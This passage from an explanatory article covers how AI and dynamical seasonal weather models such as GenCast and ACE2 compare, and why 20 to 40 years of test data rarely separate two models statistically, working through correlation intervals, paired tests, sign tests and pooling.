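| Air pressure, north of the tropics | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Air pressure, south of the tropics | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

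With ocean anomalies held fixed, GenCast was clearly less skilful than SEAS5 in the tropics and about as skilful further north. It reproduced much of the rainfall response to El Niño and La Niña without being trained to do so. Using the observed ocean greatly improved its temperature forecasts, but part of that gain is automatic because air over the sea stays close to the water temperature.

GenCast's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that strongly affects European winters, had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5. With about 20 winters, that gap could easily be due to chance. GenCast's training data also included the years up to 2018. Antonio and colleagues argue that the forecasts are still a fair test because the network was never trained with its own predictions as input, but this is a weaker test than one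 on entirely new winters. GenCast's forecasts were also more overconfident than SEAS5's.

The Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* describes a similar test of ACE2, an AI model of the atmosphere from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), over the 23 winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16. The correlation between its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation and observations was just under 0.5, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 typical of physics-based models. Globally, it was less skilful than the Met Office's dynamical model. According to Ai2's *New applications of ACE2*, it needs a thousandth of the computing that the dynamical model does, which makes it practical to run many forecasts for the same season.

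ACE2 performed poorly for the winter of 2009/10, when the North Atlantic Oscillation reached a record low and Britain had one of its coldest winters since 1884. Adam Scaife, who leads long-range forecasting at the Met Office, attributed the poor performance to the difficulty of predicting conditions outside the training data.

NeuralGCM combines physical equations with neural networks. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2025) estimates that NeuralGCM predicts the number of tropical cyclones in an ocean basin about as well as SEAS5, but calls the comparison preliminary because the two systems' data were processed differently.

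These tests compare AI weather models mainly with dynamical models, which need much more computing power. A regression on November's Niño 3.4 would need almost none and would be a natural extra baseline, because GenCast's forecasts with fixed ocean departures also used no information about how the ocean would change after 1 November. Predicting those changes requires an ocean model, and Ai2 is now coupling ACE2 to Samudra, an AI model of the global ocean.

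## Whether thirty years can separate two models

Most of the tests described so far cover 20 to 40 years, and the differences in error between models are often small. The errors of Krakauer's random forest and LASSO differed by less than 1% over 21 monsoons, and Buchmann and DelSole's best model had about 3% less error than a regression on Niño 3.4 over 37 winters. Differences this small can easily come from the particular years in the test.

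### How uncertain one correlation is

Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation r of 0.4 with the observed rainfall over n = 30 years. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, give the standard method for putting an interval around it. The first step converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because z has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Here z is 0.42 and its standard error is 1/√27 = 0.19, so the 95% interval for z is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.19, or 0.05 to 0.80. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.66. The model might be almost useless, or it might explain more than 40% of the variance.

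A rival model with a correlation of 0.5 over the same years has an interval of 0.17 to 0.73. The two intervals overlap almost completely, but the overlap doesn't settle which model is better. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, recommend calculating an interval for the difference between the scores instead of comparing separate intervals, because this method is more powerful.

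### Comparing errors year by year

When two models are tested on the same years, some of their error is shared. If a freak storm doubles the rainfall one year, for example, both will miss badly, and that doesn't show which is better. Subtracting one model's error from the other's for each year removes much of this shared error.

The usual test for a difference between two correlations assumes that each model was tested on its own independent set of years. Siegert and colleagues show the problem with this assumption using summer temperature forecasts started on 1 May of each year from 1993 to 2009. They ran one dynamical model twice, first with the same average soil and snow conditions every year and then with the actual conditions. The p-value is the chance of seeing an improvement at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

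| | Central Europe | West Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with observations, average land conditions | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with observations, actual land conditions | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two sets of forecasts | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| p-value, ordinary test | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| p-value, test that allows for shared years | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The West African improvement is tiny but more statistically significant than the other, because the two sets of forecasts were nearly identical, which makes even a small consistent difference detectable. If the correlations in the table were the true ones, the better test would detect it 54% of the time with 17 years of data, while the ordinary test would almost never detect it.

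Tests on mean square error have the same weakness. Suppose two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and one model's mean square error is 25% lower. The usual F-test treats the two error variances as if they came from independent samples. With 30 years of data, it finds a significant difference only if one variance is about 2.1 times the other, so it would detect the 25% difference well under 1% of the time. *Comparing Forecast Skill* (DelSole and Tippett, 2014) finds that this bias towards "no difference" is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment* (DelSole, 2018) adds that some real improvements may have gone undetected as a result.

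The right test helps, but it can't make up for a short record. Siegert and colleagues estimate that it would take 120 winters to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 in forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation.

### Counting wins

DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, propose a simple paired test that records which model came closer to the truth each year. If the two models are equally good and the years are independent, each should win about half the time. The running total of one model's wins minus its losses is then a random walk, which should stay within about ±2√N after N years. A change in the slope of the walk can also show when one model became better or worse.

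If a fair coin decided which model won each year, the chance of a given model winning at least 21 of 30 years would be 2.1%. The chance of either model doing so would be 4.3%. For at least 20 wins, that chance rises to 9.9%, so a two-sided 5% test requires 21.

Now suppose that one model really is closer in 60% of years. Its chance of reaching 21 wins is

Σ (from k = 21 to 30) C(30, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4³⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.18

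where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k years out of 30. The test would therefore miss the better model more than four times out of five. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of years needed is roughly

N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 190

| Share of years in which the better model is closer | Chance of detection in 30 years | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
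| 55% | 7% | about 780 |
| 60% | 18% | about 190 |
| 70% | 59% | about 50 |
| 80% | 94% | about 20 |

Being closer in 60% of years is already a large advantage. If rainfall and forecasts follow a bell curve, a well-calibrated forecast with a mean square error skill score of S beats climatology in a share of years equal to

½ + arcsin(√[S/(4 − 3S)])/π

A forecast needs a skill of 0.30 to come closer than climatology to the observed value in 60% of years. The Lusaka regression, which explains 24% of the variance, would do so in only about 59% of years, even if its coefficients were exactly right. A sign test over 30 years would usually fail to detect its skill.

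The sign test is weak partly because it ignores the size of the errors. A model could be 10 mm more accurate in 21 years and 100 mm less accurate in the other nine, and still come out ahead on the test. The Morgan–Granger–Newbold test, one of the alternatives in *Comparing Forecast Skill*, uses the sizes. It takes the sum and the difference of the two models' errors in each year and checks whether the sums correlate with the differences, which they should not if the error variances are equal. For bell-shaped errors, this test has about a 38% chance of detecting the 60% model with 30 years of data, and an 80% chance with about 80 years. But rainfall errors often aren't bell-shaped, and one flood year can dominate any test based on squared errors, whereas the sign test counts it the same as any other year.

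DelSole and Tippett tried their test on monthly forecasts of Niño 3.4 made two and a half months ahead. The simplest competitor was a regression fitted to 1982–1998, with the latest observed value of Niño 3.4 as its only predictor. In the years from 1999, it was closer to the observed value significantly more often than every dynamical model except two Canadian ones, and more often than the average of the dynamical models. In a second comparison, limited to 2011–2014, it was significantly better than only one of the dynamical models.

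DelSole and Tippett had a sample much larger than 30 because they had a forecast for every month. Those months are not independent, since a model that forecasts an El Niño badly in November will probably do so in December too, and long winning streaks then happen by chance more often than the test assumes. They tried several corrections and found that the conclusions depended on which one they used, so they applied the test without correction and stated that it assumes independence.

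### Pooling cells, seasons and regions

A rainfall map with 1,000 grid cells gives 30,000 comparisons over 30 years, but these are not independent, because a wet season usually covers many cells at once and a model that handles it well does so in most of them. If the yearly score differences of every pair of cells have a correlation of ρ, then m cells are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 1,000 cells are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and no number of extra cells would raise that noticeably.

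Siegert and colleagues found that actual land conditions significantly improved the temperature forecasts in 443 of 6,964 land cells, or 6.4%, when chance alone would give 5%. If the cells were independent, the probability of getting so many by chance would be about one in five million. They estimate that the map has only about 90 independent regions, so 6.4% would not be unusual by chance.

Pooling seasons adds more, because April's weather is less closely related to October's. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, corrects for the remaining dependence by replacing the number of cases, N, with N(1 − r₁)/(1 + r₁), where r₁ is the correlation between one score difference and the next. With four seasons a year for 30 years and r₁ = 0.3, the 120 cases are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with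 strong dependence*, show that the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard paired test of average errors, loses power as the dependence grows, so ignoring strong dependence can also hide real differences.

Pooling also compares the models' average performance rather than their performance in a particular case. In East Africa, Scheuerer and colleagues detected no skill under any penalty in two of the three seasons they tested, so pooling those seasons with October–December would mostly add noise.

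The El Niño forecasting system *LatENSO v1.0* was tested on a pool of 394 forecasts that start in only 36 different years. Its developers therefore resampled whole years, keeping each year's forecasts together, and scored every system on the same resampled years. They could resolve differences in correlation as small as 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the pair of systems. These figures may be slightly too low, because El Niño events run from one calendar year into the next. *Testing the tests* (2018) finds that resampling methods that allow for dependence in time need large samples to be accurate, which limits their use with short records.

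More test years are hard to find because every year kept for testing is lost to training, as *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), another study of an AI weather model, points out. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) also tested its AI models on years before their training data began. Most of the models had trained on data from 1979 onwards, which left at most about six recent monsoon onsets for an independent test. Hindcasts for 1965–1978 added 14 more. Even with these extra years, the study could not rank the models definitively.

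### When the scores disagree

Which model ranks first can depend on the score used. In the *LatENSO v1.0* comparison, one of the new models had an average correlation with Niño 3.4 of 0.619 over leads of 1 to 18 months, lower than the 0.631 to 0.654 of the established models limited to the same region of the Pacific. But it came first at telling El Niño months (above +1 °C) from other months at leads of 10 to 18 months, with an AUC of 0.819 against 0.752 to 0.767 for all the established models.

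Neither gap was statistically clear. The second looks larger, but the record contains only 11 separate warm spells above that threshold. A researcher who chose between the two scores after seeing the results could report either ranking.

### Undetected differences and lucky winners

It is easy to mistake a non-significant difference between two models for evidence that they perform equally well. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), neural networks predicting stock prices had slightly larger errors than a forecast that repeated the previous day's value, but the difference was not significant over 966 trading days. The paper concludes that the test lacked power, not that the networks matched the simple forecast.

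A rough calculation for LASSO and the elastic net shows how little 30 years can establish. Suppose both models are well calibrated and have a true skill of 0.20, and their forecasts have a correlation of 0.92. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.98, and the yearly difference in squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 (with the rainfall variance set to 1). Over 30 years, the 95% interval for the difference in skill is about ±0.12, more than half of either model's skill.

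To show that two models are equivalent, a forecaster has to name the largest difference that would not matter and then show that the interval lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 0.05, this pair would need about 350 years of data for an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a real difference can take even more data. If the elastic net's squared error were truly 3% lower, roughly the advantage left in Zou and Hastie's simulations after adding back the noise, the Morgan–Granger–Newbold test would need about 1,300 years.

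So a finding of "no significant difference" between a LASSO and a neural network doesn't prove that the network has nothing to offer. It is equally weak evidence for switching to the network, because a loss of skill could have gone undetected.

The opposite error is to trust the top score. Suppose ten models all have a true correlation of 0.4, and their 30-year scores, after conversion to z, have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The best of the ten will typically score about 0.50, and its score will probably fall back towards 0.4 in new years. *LatENSO v1.0* fixes the criteria for four main comparisons in advance and warns that some of its many other comparisons will look convincing by chance.

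### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When a test can't separate two models, forecasters often choose the simpler one. A regression on one index takes almost no computing time, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check it. It also has fewer settings to tune, so tuning is less likely to produce a good score by chance. These are advantages over a neural network, but they hardly apply to the choice between LASSO and the elastic net, since both run in seconds on an ordinary computer.

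A model with fewer predictors isn't always more stable. LASSO's choice between two versions of an index can depend on a single year. A mistake can also go unnoticed in a small model. DelSole and Shukla's monsoon regressions used only two or three predictors, but one came from the wrong winter, and they didn't correct it until 2006.

A 30-year record is too short to measure a gain in skill of 0.02. The main argument for the more complex model is that a small loss of skill recurs every year. For a forecast that guides planting across a whole country, a gain of 0.02 might be worth far more than the cost of computing it.

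Weather forecasters can weigh this trade-off with much better information. In *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, Siegert (2026) tested whether five AI weather models could run with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The two versions started from identical conditions on 52 dates and produced nearly identical forecasts, so he could typically detect changes in global error of 0.03% to 0.33%, depending on the model. The 16-bit version changed the error by at most 1.4% and ran 1.3 to 3.5 times faster. Some of the differences were statistically significant but too small to matter. The loss was equivalent to less than one hour of lead time for forecasts up to eight days ahead.

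A seasonal forecaster has to set the tolerance by judgement. *LatENSO v1.0* keeps the simplest of its candidate designs that scores within 0.005 of the best in correlation. That margin is much smaller than the differences of 0.02 to 0.10 that its final test could detect, so chance could still favour a more complicated design. But a wide tolerance, like the one-standard-error rule, would often reject a useful El Niño regression in favour of climatology. The forecaster also has to consider evidence from outside the test, such as known physics or results from simulations and other regions.

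The forecaster may not need to choose between models. Because the best model is hard to identify, Siegert and colleagues suggest running several and combining them. The squared error of a two-model average is lower than the mean of the two models' squared errors by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. For the LASSO and elastic net pair above, averaging would raise the skill from 0.20 to about 0.21. The gain can be larger when the models differ more, but the average isn't guaranteed to beat the best model. *Comparing Forecast Skill* found that the average of several dynamical models predicted El Niño significantly better than any single model, but in DelSole and Tippett's later comparison the two Canadian models beat the average.
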